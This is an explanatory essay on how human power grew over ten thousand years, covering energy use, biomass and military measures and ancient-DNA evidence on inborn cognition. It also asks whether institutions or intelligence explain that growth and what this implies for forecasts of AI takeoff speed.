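# The growth of human power over ten thousand years: what it shows about institutions and intelligence

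## What is the argument from ten thousand years of history?

Human beings have become far more powerful since the last ice age ended and the Holocene epoch began, about 11,700 years ago. A few million foragers have become more than eight billion people, most of them living under governments that command factories, power stations and armies. The human brain, on the usual view, has stayed much the same. Some writers conclude that institutions such as states, writing, markets, religions and schools make a species dominant, rather than intelligence. Others accept both facts but reply that intelligence compounds through institutions. Most of the evidence comes from archaeology, anthropology and economic history, but people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have joined the dispute because each side draws conclusions from it about machines.

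In 10,000 BCE the people of what is now France lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* (Romano, Lozano and Fernández-López de Pablo, 2022) puts the usual size of a mobile band at 20 to 40 people from several families. Neighbouring bands formed a regional group, whose members met and exchanged information with each other more than with outsiders. Simulations by the archaeologist Martin Wobst suggest that such a group had 175 to 300 members in good conditions. Another archaeologist, Lewis Binford, proposed that mobile people who live off land animals do not exceed 3.4 per 100 square kilometres. At that density mainland France would hold about 19,000 people, and even at Binford's higher ceiling for people who also live off rivers and coasts, it would hold fewer than 100,000. These estimates rely on recent foragers,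 many of whom live on land that farmers did not want, so the true number may have been higher, but it was still tiny compared with today's population of about 66 million. People in France today are biologically nearly the same as those foragers, but they live under a government that registers every birth, taxes nearly every sale and has nuclear missiles at sea.

### The terms

Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings and to prevail over rivals. A village that drains a marsh has some power, and so does a navy that can close a strait. Rough measures of power are population, energy use, share of the living world and military force.

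Inborn cognition is the mental capacity people would have from their genes under a given upbringing. Reading and long division are not part of it, because people learn them from others. Suppose families in Lyon could adopt a hundred newborns from the bands of 10,000 BCE. If those children did as well at school as their classmates, on average, inborn cognition would not have changed since then.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and practices that people learn from others and build up over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give four conditions for it. Someone changes a way of doing things, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that one improvement follows another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat improves on the habit. Homing pigeons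 meet all four conditions in a simple form. In one experiment, a novice flew with an experienced bird, then became the experienced bird for the next novice. After five such generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had kept the same partner or flown alone. Human culture goes much further. The !Kung of the Kalahari depend on bows, arrow poison and a knowledge of edible plants that no individual could work out in a lifetime. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, whom Mesoudi and Thornton quote, found it amazing that "the same brain" also equips the Inuit for the Arctic and the Ache for the forests of Paraguay. The argument from history makes the same comparison between periods rather than places.

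The meaning of "institution" is somewhat unclear, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*. Here it means a lasting set of rules, roles and records that coordinates the actions of many people. In a law court, for example, the office of judge, the procedure and the archive of past cases remain when individual judges and litigants leave. The economist Douglass North used the word more narrowly in *Economic Performance through Time* (1993). He defined institutions as the rules of the game, both written laws and unwritten norms, together with the means of enforcing them. He classed firms, churches and universities as organisations, which are the players. Sociologists usually count governments and universities as institutions too, and the argument from history relies on that wider usage.

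In *Institutions*, North (1991) also explained why large societies need institutions when small ones can manage with few. In game theory terms, self-interested people will usually cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved in the past, and are few in number. A forager band meets all of these conditions, but a merchant who ships cloth to a foreign port may meet none of them. Long-distance trade grew up with standard weights and measures, notaries, consuls, and merchant courts, which made up for the missing conditions.

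### Institutions, technology and knowledge

People who make the argument often don't distinguish institutions from technology and knowledge, which also changed. A plough is technology, knowing when to sow is knowledge, and the rule for who owns the harvest is an institution. Farmers need all three to feed a city, but each can change without the others. A conquering army, for example, may change property law overnight without changing the ploughs.

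They also contribute to one another, which makes them easy to confuse. North mentions the search for a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude at sea. A large public reward, which is an institutional device, drew people to the problem. They gained knowledge about keeping time, which led to a new technology, the chronometer, that made navies and merchant fleets more powerful. North thought that institutions influence what a society learns by setting the incentives. In medieval Europe, the returns to military technology could be high, as could the returns to refining religious doctrine in Rome from Constantine onward.

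Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) would not draw the line where North does. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they treat markets, bureaucracies and democracies as a kind of technology that gathers and condenses what many people know. A market price, for instance, summarizes a great deal of information about supply and demand that buyers don't need to understand. They still distinguish these social technologies from steam and electricity, and that distinction is the one that matters for the argument from history. If most of the growth in power came from coal and engines, a defender of institutions has to show that institutions brought about the engines.

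### The steps

With these terms the argument can be set out in five steps, each of which invites its own test.

1. **Human power has grown enormously since the ice age.** North compresses the ten thousand years since the first farms into a 24-hour clock. Change is very slow for the first twelve hours. World population reaches perhaps 300 million at the time of Christ and 800 million by 1750, and all of modern economic growth falls in the last 35 minutes. Testing this step is a matter of measurement: how much did numbers, energy use and military force grow, and when?
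2. **Inborn cognition did not grow with it.** Here the tests are biological. Do ancient skulls and ancient DNA bear the claim out? And when schooled populations score higher on tests of reasoning, has anything changed besides what people have learned?
3. **A constant cannot explain a change.** If the brain was the same before and after, the difference must lie elsewhere. No excavation can settle this step, because it is a question of logic: does a constant brain show that intelligence matters little?
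4. **Institutions did change.** Bands gave way to chiefdoms, kingdoms and bureaucracies. To test the step one has to ask why growth began when it did, and what states and war, writing, markets and moralizing religions each added.
5. **So institutions, and not intelligence, drive dominance.** The best tests are cases in which similar peoples lived under different institutions, and the period after 1800, when most of the growth came and when science and fossil fuels were changing as fast as governments were.

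The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?*, put the claim of an unchanged brain bluntly: "Everything we call culture and civilization we've built with the same body and brain." Gould denied any biological change in the past 40,000 or 50,000 years, which is wrong, since a mutation that lets adults digest milk arose in northern Europe perhaps 8,000 years ago. The argument can still hold because it depends only on the brain, and the psychologist Steven Pinker told PBS that a complex trait such as a new cognitive ability could not have evolved in so short a time. The anthropologist Henry Harpending and the physicist Gregory Cochran hold that human evolution sped up after the invention of farming.

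The fifth step does not follow from the first four, even if they are all true. Technology, knowledge and population changed along with institutions, so ruling out intelligence as a cause still leaves several others. The claim that institutions were a cause therefore needs direct evidence.

### Two readings of the same record

The view that power grew independently of intelligence may be called the decoupling reading. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, states it in the book *Better without AI*, in a passage that a commenter quotes in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Chapman disputes the common argument that people are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than people would be more powerful still. He replies that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Technologies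 that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the gains of the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from any rise in innate intelligence. Chapman considers the role of intelligence in science and technology mainly unknown.

The sentence about chimpanzees goes too far. By 10,000 BCE people had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees had never left tropical Africa. Another participant in the same discussion points out that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from one another. Chapman is more accurate about proportions, since the great bulk of the growth did come late. The passage also credits "cultural evolution" and does not mention institutions, so a reader could accept all of it and still attribute the growth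 to better tools.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a similar but fuller case. Vinding argues that people today differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and the science it makes possible, and technology that each generation improves. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics as people do now, but nobody could teach them. On this account, the leap came mostly between early and modern humans, and more from people learning from one another than from changes inside their brains. Vinding calls it a step from zero to one, which a species can take only once. For example, people can use more energy than they do now, but they cannot repeat the step from harvesting none to harvesting some.

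On the strongest version of the decoupling reading, an observer in 10,000 BCE who knew everything about the human brain and nothing else would have had no reason to expect Rome, let alone a power grid. Clever people have lived everywhere and at all times, and in most places their cleverness changed little. North gives the example of the *suq*, the bazaar economy of North Africa and the Middle East. Its traders bargain with great skill, but weights and measures are only partly standard, nobody publishes prices, and traders make money by knowing more than the other party. Their ingenuity goes into haggling, and the bazaar stays as it is. More intelligent animals also don't generally rule less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards and are fairly often killed by them, according to the opening post of the discussion that quotes Chapman.

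The compounding reading starts from the same facts. No other animal has a court, a currency or a school, and none could run one. A certain level of intelligence, given time, produces knowledge and institutions, which help the next generation produce more, as a deposit grows at a fixed interest rate. On this view, one would expect human power to grow for ten thousand years while the brain stayed the same. Farrell and colleagues, who do not want to exaggerate the power of lone minds, still write that social technologies "would have no purchase" without the capacity of individuals to perceive the world, model it and form new goals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on evolution and AI, attributes human dominance over stronger and faster species to intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence". Even Vinding grants that the human brain is uniquely able to learn from others and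 cooperate with them, which is nearly enough to support the compounding reading.

### Why forecasters of AI care

The two sides disagree most about what would happen if intelligence itself increased, which did not happen during the Holocene. This is the case that interests AI forecasters. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people "takeoff", and they disagree about how fast it would be. A takeoff would be fast if a company's AI systems went from matching its research staff to outclassing every living scientist within six months, and slow if the same change took thirty years.

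If power depends mainly on institutions and stored knowledge, a more intelligent machine would still have to work through laboratories, supply chains, courts and customers, and its intelligence would not by itself make these faster. Vinding concludes that a sudden takeoff by a single AI system is unlikely, but denies that this is a reason for complacency. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also base a forecast on the role of institutions, as do James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas.

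On the compounding reading, the slowness of past progress is less reassuring, because much of it came from limits that software does not share. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Such a system could also have expert knowledge of every field at once, so a finding in one field would not go unnoticed in another for decades. The opening post expresses uncertainty about how much this would add. Chimpanzees hardly accumulate knowledge and humans do, but accumulating it much better than humans may matter less than being able to accumulate it at all.

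## How much has human power grown since the ice age?

Humanity now uses about 24,000 times as much energy a year as it did in the early Holocene. This figure is based on estimates by geologists who propose ending the Holocene around 1950 and calling the period since then the Anthropocene. They estimate that about 4 million people lived in the early Holocene, each using about 6.2 gigajoules (GJ) a year, nearly all of it as food and firewood. That is roughly the energy in one barrel of oil, or twice what a person needs to eat. By 2020 there were about 7.8 billion people, each using an average of about 75 GJ a year.

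- Early Holocene: 4 million × 6.2 GJ ≈ 25 million GJ a year
- 2020: 7,800 million × 75 GJ ≈ 585,000 million GJ a year

The second total is about 23,600 times the first, because population grew about 1,950-fold and energy per person about 12-fold. Population doubled about 11 times and energy per person about 3.6 times, so population growth accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

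That split is arithmetic and reveals little about causes, because each factor increases the other. More than half of the people now alive depend on artificial fertiliser, and industrial farming uses about ten units of energy for each unit of food energy it produces. But the split matters for the argument from history because, even if the brain stayed the same, the number of brains grew nearly 2,000-fold, so only the intelligence of each person could have been constant.

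| Date | People (millions) | Energy per person (GJ a year) | Total, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Holocene | 4 | 6.2 | 1 |
| About 2300 BCE | 27 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1670 | 600 | 13.5 | 330 |
| 1850 | 1,250 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 1950 | 2,500 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 2020 | 7,800 | 75 | 24,000 |

Whether most of the growth is recent depends on how one measures it. Total energy use doubled about once every 1,400 years until 1670 and has doubled about once every 57 years since, but more than half of the doublings came before 1670 because that period was so much longer. Measured in joules, nearly all the growth is recent. People used about 22 zettajoules (a zettajoule is a trillion GJ) between 1950 and 2020, compared with about 14.6 in the whole of the Holocene before 1950.

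The early figures are rough, and they depend on what counts as human energy use. In *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling in Earth history*, Lenton, Pichler and Weisz (2016) include all the plants that people and their animals eat, such as the hay fed to an ox. They estimate that foragers used 7 to 15 GJ per person a year and farming societies 45 to 75 GJ, with a starting population of 2 to 4 million. Total use in 2000 comes to about 600 billion GJ, around 10,000 times the total for foragers.

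Both accounts show total energy use growing by about four orders of magnitude, but they differ on when energy use per person grew. In the geologists' figures, it little more than doubled before 1670 and then rose more than fivefold. In Lenton and colleagues' figures, it rose fivefold with farming and has only about doubled since 1850. The two sets of figures therefore give different answers about whether farming or coal did more to increase individual power.

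### The share of the living world

Human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP, is one measure of how much of the planet people have taken over, which energy totals don't show. Net primary production is the carbon that plants turn into new growth each year. HANPP adds the growth that people harvest, graze or burn to the growth lost when they replace, say, a forest with a less productive field. Researchers usually give it as a percentage of what natural vegetation would produce if people left the land alone.

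*Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) reports that HANPP rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005. No comparable figure exists for the early Holocene, but the forager totals of Lenton and colleagues equal less than 0.003 percent of the energy land plants capture today. HANPP also counts vegetation lost in fires that people set, so the true starting share was higher, though probably still very small.

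In the same 95 years, population nearly quadrupled and economic output grew 17-fold, so HANPP grew much more slowly than either. Farmers got more from each field, and coal and oil replaced firewood and draught animals. In Austria before 1950, feeding draught animals took 15 to 20 percent of all farmland. A society that replaces its horses with tractors becomes more powerful by most standards, but its HANPP may fall. The measure also has a ceiling near 100 percent, so it can't register another thousandfold rise. It is best read as a sign of how little room is left for other species.

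Comparing mammals by weight shows the same displacement more directly. People make up 36 percent of all mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). These shares are based on estimates by Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, which multiplies the number of animals of each kind by their average weight. The group published its census of wild species in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023).

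The group's newest estimates go back to 1850. Since then, the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of people and domesticated animals has reached about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Nature Asia's summary of the same research gives the wild decline more cautiously as "more than half". Milo's group also multiplied the mass of each kind of animal by the distance it travels in a year. By that measure, people move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined.

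At 50 kilograms each, the four million people alive at the start of the Holocene weighed about 0.2 million tonnes. Our World in Data puts the weight of land mammals 10,000 years ago at about 90 million tonnes, nearly all of it wild, so wild land mammals outweighed people roughly 450 to 1. Today people outweigh wild land mammals about 20 to 1.

The prehistoric figure in that comparison is weak. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite pre-human figures have largely ignored their uncertainty, and that criticism applies to the comparison here too. *Circling the drain* starts from 300 million tonnes, but it counts vertebrates rather than mammals alone. A larger starting figure would change the ratio but make the reversal more dramatic, so it wouldn't alter the direction of the change.

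A species' total weight alone does not prove that it is powerful. Cattle make up 38 percent of mammal biomass, slightly more than people, because people breed and feed them.

Humans also had considerable power before farming. Land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, and a quarter of that weight had gone before farming spread. In the Americas, ground sloths disappeared from regions where people had newly arrived. The climate was changing too, and some later extinctions fit climate change better than they fit hunting. Lenton and colleagues add that foragers who burned land to hunt or clear it may have helped kill off large animals and may have turned parts of Australia into desert shrub, although researchers dispute how often they lit such fires. Still, foragers probably helped wipe out many large species. If so, a few million people with spears and fire were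 already changing whole continents while using about a barrel of oil's worth of energy each, an effect that energy figures barely reflect.

### Military force

Numbers and energy mainly measure power over nature. The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris has made the most ambitious attempt to measure power over rivals. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) built an index to help explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. It measures what he calls social development, a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done, which is close to power in the sense used here.

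The index has four parts: energy capture per person (all the energy people obtain as food, fuel and raw materials), the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. Each part is worth up to 250 points, and whichever of two regions, "East" or "West", scores higher in the year 2000 gets all 250. Morris compares only the leading area of each region at a given date. The Western area starts in the Middle East, includes Italy under Rome and ends in North America, while the Eastern area is mostly in China.

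Energy and city size allow scoring by simple proportion, but there is no single quantity of war to measure. Morris considers how many fighters a society can field, then adjusts for the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their defences and their supplies. He gives the United States of 2000 the full 250 points and works backwards, judging how many times stronger each period's forces were than those of the period before. The Western scores come out as follows:

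| Year | War-making score |
|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 0.01 |
| 1 CE | 0.12 |
| 1500 | 0.13 |
| 1800 | 0.5 |
| 1900 | 5 |
| 2000 | 250 |

Some of the evidence behind these judgements is concrete. A trained infantryman in Napoleon's time could fire about four shots a minute, and in one 18th-century exercise fewer than half the musketeers hit a target 30 metres wide from 60 metres away. A British rifle of 1900 normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, and an American M16 can fire 700 to 950. But turning thousands of such facts into one ratio is guesswork. Morris calls his 50-to-1 ratio between 2000 and 1900 a "guesstimate" and thinks 100 to 1 just as plausible. In one passage he describes the 20th-century increase as twentyfold, which would leave the total well short of 250, but this looks like a slip because his scores and his explicit ratio both give fiftyfold.

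Explosive power alone would give a far larger jump. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with a yield of at least 50 million tons of TNT, about 70 times everything the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years. Morris reasonably treats nuclear weapons as one part of a larger military system, but this leaves a lot to judgement. Even the present is hard to score. Morris puts the West ahead of the East by 20 to 1 in 2000, while the wargame designer James Dunnigan's ratings, which Morris discusses, make the United States only three to five times as strong as China. Since two careful observers can differ by a factor of four or more about well-documented modern armies, a score for Sumer is too uncertain to rely on.

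The scores rise 25,000-fold, from 0.01 to 250, which is very close to the growth in energy use only by coincidence. Morris chose 0.01 because it is a convenient round number and the smallest step on his scale. He gives earlier societies zero, although he is sure they fought wars.

Western armies were about as strong in 1500 as in the time of Augustus, but they had been much weaker in between. Rome had roughly 250,000 men under arms in the 30s BCE, and medieval armies rarely reached a tenth the size of Rome's. Morris's score falls to 0.04 by 600 CE, recovers to 0.13 by 1500, then rises about fourfold by 1800, tenfold in the 19th century and perhaps fiftyfold in the 20th. The scores involve guesswork, but halving all those before 2000 would still leave fifteen centuries without clear net growth, followed by a very rapid rise.

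The combined index deserves more caution than the broad pattern it shows. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, notes that its four parts are nominally weighted equally, but energy generally supplies 75 percent or more of the total. Rome, for example, earns around 34 points for using about 31,000 kilocalories per person per day, but fewer than 10 for having a city of a million people and 0.12 for its legions. The index therefore mostly measures energy use, and war and writing add almost nothing to it until modern times. Currie still thinks the broad pattern is sound, because city sizes alone, which historians know better than most of the other quantities, give much the same picture of East and West.

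### Is energy use power?

Morris has since defended energy as the right thing to measure. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris, 2022), he argues that people can have the things they value, from hospitals to churches, only if they capture more energy than their bodies need. He is writing about prosperity, but the reasoning also applies to power, since armies need food to march. Among his critics, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow called attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly", and the economic historian Gregory Clark holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier.

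Morris disagrees with Clark, pointing out that houses in 1500 CE were far better than those of several thousand years earlier. Who is right matters less for the growth of power, because most of that growth up to 1800 came from larger populations. A kingdom of ten million poor farmers can drain more marshes and raise more soldiers than a band of thirty well-fed foragers, so power could have grown enormously even if Clark is right about living standards.

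The choice between leading regions and world averages matters more. Morris's figure for the leading region in 2000 is 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, or about 350 GJ a year, nearly five times the world average of 75 GJ. His lowest figure for foragers, 4,000 kilocalories a day, is almost the same as the geologists' 6.2 GJ a year. Energy per person therefore rose more than 50-fold by his method and 12-fold by theirs. The leading region's figure is more useful for judging who would win a war, but the world average is the better guide to what the species as a whole can do.

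Energy use is a poor guide to military strength, even within one region. Morris estimates that between Rome and the United States of 2000, energy use per person grew by a factor of about 7.4 and war-making capacity by a factor of about 2,000. His war scores are uncertain, but no plausible correction would close that gap. The amount of energy people use also doesn't show how well they use it, and since 1850 they have produced more and more with each unit.

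Success against rivals also depends on the rivals. In the 7th century Arab armies quickly conquered the Persian Empire and much of the Byzantine one. Morris attributes this more to the collapse of the empires' administrations than to any great Arab strength. The United States in 2000 had the highest war-making score in his index, but over the next decade it struggled to defeat lightly armed opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

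## Have inborn human abilities really stayed the same?

Human genes have changed measurably since the ice age, and the variants that became more common include many associated with higher intelligence-test scores today. Nobody knows whether people are born any more able as a result. But any such change was probably too small and too early to explain most of the growth in human power.

The ideal test would be to bring up newborns from 10,000 BCE in present-day Lyon. Plant breeders do something equivalent by growing two strains in the same soil, so that any average difference must come from the seed. Nobody can do this with people who died twelve thousand years ago, so researchers study their skulls and DNA instead.

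### Skulls and single genes

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues compared nearly a thousand skulls, from early human ancestors to people of the last century. They concluded that brains grew over two million years and then shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested, by analogy with ants, that people in large societies could rely on what others knew and so needed less brain tissue.

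Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same data and found no shrinkage. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last hundred years, leaving few from the millennia when the change supposedly happened. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that many independent measurements show smaller brains today than at the end of the ice age, but invited more work on when and why the change happened.

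Neither result would support the idea that better brains explain the growth in power. If DeSilva's group is right, brains shrank while cities and armies grew. Brain volume also depends on body size and childhood nutrition, so even a real decrease may not be genetic.

Claims about particular genes have held up less well. In 2005 the geneticist Bruce Lahn's group reported that variants of two genes, ASPM and microcephalin, had spread rapidly under natural selection, the ASPM variant within about the last 6,000 years. Rare faults in either gene cause babies to be born with very small brains, so the reports seemed to show that the human brain was still evolving. But researchers, including Lahn's own group, then found that the favoured variants did not predict intelligence-test scores.

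### Ancient DNA

In April 2026, Akbari, Perry and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature*, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. They looked for natural selection, which occurs when people with a certain genetic variant leave more descendants than people without it.

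Selection is hard to detect because migration changes gene frequencies far more than selection does. About 4,500 years ago, for example, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread across Europe, and their ancestry soon made up 40 to 80 percent of Europeans' ancestry. This migration changed the frequency of almost every gene variant at once, whether or not the variant was useful.

To separate the two causes, Akbari and colleagues first used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict how common a variant should be among people of that ancestry. Then they tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. In simplified form, their equation for each variant is:

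log (p / (1 − p)) = a + s × t + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the person's population, t is the date, g is the part that ancestry explains, and a is a constant. The aim is to estimate s, the strength of selection, which differs clearly from zero only if the variant kept rising, or kept falling, across many places and periods. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, the geneticist who led the research, describes ancient Europe as an archipelago of small populations, each isolated for a few centuries between migrations. If a variant's frequency changes in the same direction in nearly all of these populations, chance is a poor explanation.

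Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome that each had a more than 99 percent probability of being under selection. No earlier study of ancient DNA had found more than 21. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 percent of gene copies in 4,000 years. But this kind of selection accounts for only about 2 percent of the change in gene frequencies. The anthropologist John Hawks had argued in 2007, with Harpending, Cochran and others, that human evolution had recently accelerated. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, he welcomes the new results as confirmation.

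The strongest signals were concentrated in genes that affect immunity, with no detectable excess in genes that affect behaviour or mental illness. Selection could still have acted on behaviour, because behavioural traits depend on thousands of variants whose individual effects are too weak to stand out. Akbari and colleagues therefore also added up the variants associated with each trait and tested whether the totals had changed. They did this for 563 sets of results from genetic studies of living people, and 44 showed a significant trend on all three of their tests. The table gives some of the trends, in standard deviations of the total among living people, with standard errors.

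| Score for | Change per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Smoking | −0.68 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Brain volume | no significant trend |

A rise of 0.74 is considerable. Someone whose genetic score for intelligence-test performance was average ten thousand years ago would rank at about the 23rd percentile on that score today. Reich says that the rise was fastest between about 5,000 and 2,000 years ago and that there has been almost no change since.

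### What a polygenic score measures

These totals are polygenic scores. Researchers construct one for intelligence-test results in the following way:

1. They collect DNA and test results from a large number of living people, often hundreds of thousands.
2. At each of millions of places where human DNA varies, they check whether people with one variant do slightly better on average than people with another. The difference becomes that variant's weight. A typical weight is a minute fraction of a point.
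3. For any new person, they count the copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiply by the weight and add up the results. With three variants weighted +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3, a person who has two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2.

The third step produces a number from any DNA, even DNA from an 8,000-year-old tooth, whether or not the weights are valid for that person's environment. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* lists the conditions for treating the number as an estimate of the trait. The effects of genes and environment must add together, the trait must not vary with ancestry among the people whose data supplied the weights, and the new person must live in a similar range of environments to theirs. A Bronze Age shepherd lived far outside that range, so the last condition is not met.

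Genetic variants associated with smoking today have become steadily rarer over the past ten thousand years, but Europeans have had tobacco for only about 460 years (The New York Times, 2026), so selection must have acted on some other effect of these variants. The same could be true of the variants in the schooling score, since there were no schools for most of the period.

The weights can also fail because most variants in a score do not affect the trait themselves and only tend to be inherited with nearby variants that do. Hawks notes that these associations differ between populations, including past ones, so a variant that helps predict a trait in modern Britain may not help in Neolithic Anatolia.

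### Did selection really act on these variants?

For about a decade, geneticists believed that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller, until two papers in 2019 traced nearly all of the evidence to population stratification. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, explains the error. If northerners were taller only because they ate better, a study that mixed northerners and southerners would still link every variant more common in the north to height. A score built from thousands of these variants would then show a large genetic difference in height that did not exist.

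Scores for cognition are especially prone to confounding. Gusev cites an estimate by Tan and colleagues (2024) that confounding of some kind accounts for more than 60 percent of the effects in standard genetic studies of cognitive performance, compared with about 10 percent for height. He also describes work by Smith and colleagues (2025), who found traces of stratification in schooling scores even when they applied the scores to ancient DNA.

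Akbari and colleagues knew this history and designed several checks. The height score shows an enormous trend without their correction for ancestry, and the trend disappears with it, as it should. They also recalculated the schooling trend in ancient Europeans with weights from East Asian studies. Ancestry and environment may distort those weights too, but there is no reason for the distortions to match those in Europe. The upward trend still reappeared on all three tests, which is the most persuasive evidence that the schooling result is real.

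Another check used weights estimated from family data. A child inherits one of each parent's two gene copies by chance, so family background can't explain differences linked to which copy was inherited. With these weights the schooling score again rose, but the evidence was weak, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.029 before correcting for the 34 traits tested. No other trait passed all three tests even at this loose standard. Those traits included cognitive performance, so the intelligence-test result lacks the same support, although the samples may have been too small to detect a real effect.

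Outside opinion is divided. Gusev told The New York Times that the findings "still require a leap of faith". Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier search for selection in Reich's laboratory, finds the individual variants convincing but is less convinced by the trends in scores. Selection probably did favour many of the variants in the schooling score, but it is harder to tell what those variants did for the people who carried them.

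Selection may have favored something other than intelligence. The variants that raise the schooling, income and intelligence-test scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection for a leaner body could have raised all three scores. Akbari and colleagues also tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the part that reflects other traits, such as persistence, and found that both rose by similar amounts. Reich suspects that selection favored a general tendency to defer rewards, or to have fewer children and invest more in each. One reason is that the schooling score is closely tied to the age at which women have their first child, and Reich says that its signal disappears after controlling for that age.

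If selection had favoured intelligence as such, one might also expect it to have continued. But according to Reich, the schooling score in Iceland fell by about 0.1 standard deviations during the past century, about 16 times as fast as its long-term rise. Gusev argues, however, that stratification could explain this result, since family data show no genetic link between schooling and number of children.

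The researchers don't claim that people have become more intelligent. The Broad Institute, where several of them work, states in its announcement *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". Akbari makes a similar point in Harvard Magazine's *Humans Haven’t Stopped Evolving*, noting that genes interact with environments that nobody can now observe.

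### Why the scores can't rank living peoples

The result gives no basis for ranking living populations by ability. It describes a trend over time within West Eurasia, which can't show how people there compare with people elsewhere, where the same thing may have happened. Something similar apparently happened in East Asia. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from eastern Eurasia and found that selection had pushed individual variants and complex traits in much the same directions as in the west. For most other regions, including Africa, there is too little ancient DNA to tell whether the same thing happened.

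Comparing the scores of different peoples directly doesn't work either. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that two populations can differ at many places in the genome and still have the same average genetic value for a trait. One population has more of the trait-raising variants at some places and fewer at others, and the differences cancel out. We can't tell from current scores whether this has happened, because they become less accurate as people become genetically more distant from those whose data were used to calculate the weights. Average scores also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to the trait.

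Gusev shows how bad the problem is. He computed a score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using weights from a study that had detected almost no genetic effect, so the score was close to meaningless. It still put Europeans nearly one standard deviation below the world average and Africans more than half a standard deviation above it. Europeans ranked highest for cognitive performance when the weights came from a standard study, but Africans ranked highest when the weights came from family data. Changing one technical setting reordered the populations again.

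The same weakness affects comparisons between ancient peoples, including one that would matter a great deal to the argument from history if it were sound. Reich reports that the hunter-gatherers of Europe, the people who lived in France in 10,000 BCE, average three standard deviations below living people on the intelligence-test score, while the early farmers who spread into Europe from the Near East average about the same as people today. Taken literally, this would place the typical forager below all but about one in 700 people now alive, although such foragers made their own tools, clothes and shelter and lived by outwitting animals. More likely, weights from modern Britons are inaccurate for people of such different ancestry. Reich attributes the gap to migration and does not count it as evidence of selection. The figure of 0.74 excludes the gap because it measures only the drift within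 populations of similar ancestry.

### Size and timing

Suppose the whole rise of 0.74 reflected cognitive ability. The gain in ability would then depend on how well the score predicts test results. If the score accounted for a tenth of the variation in people's test results, its correlation with them would be about 0.32. The expected gain would be 0.32 × 0.74, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which is 3.5 points on an IQ scale. Variants missing from the score may have changed too, so the true gain could be larger. If the score captured ability perfectly, the gain would be about 11 points.

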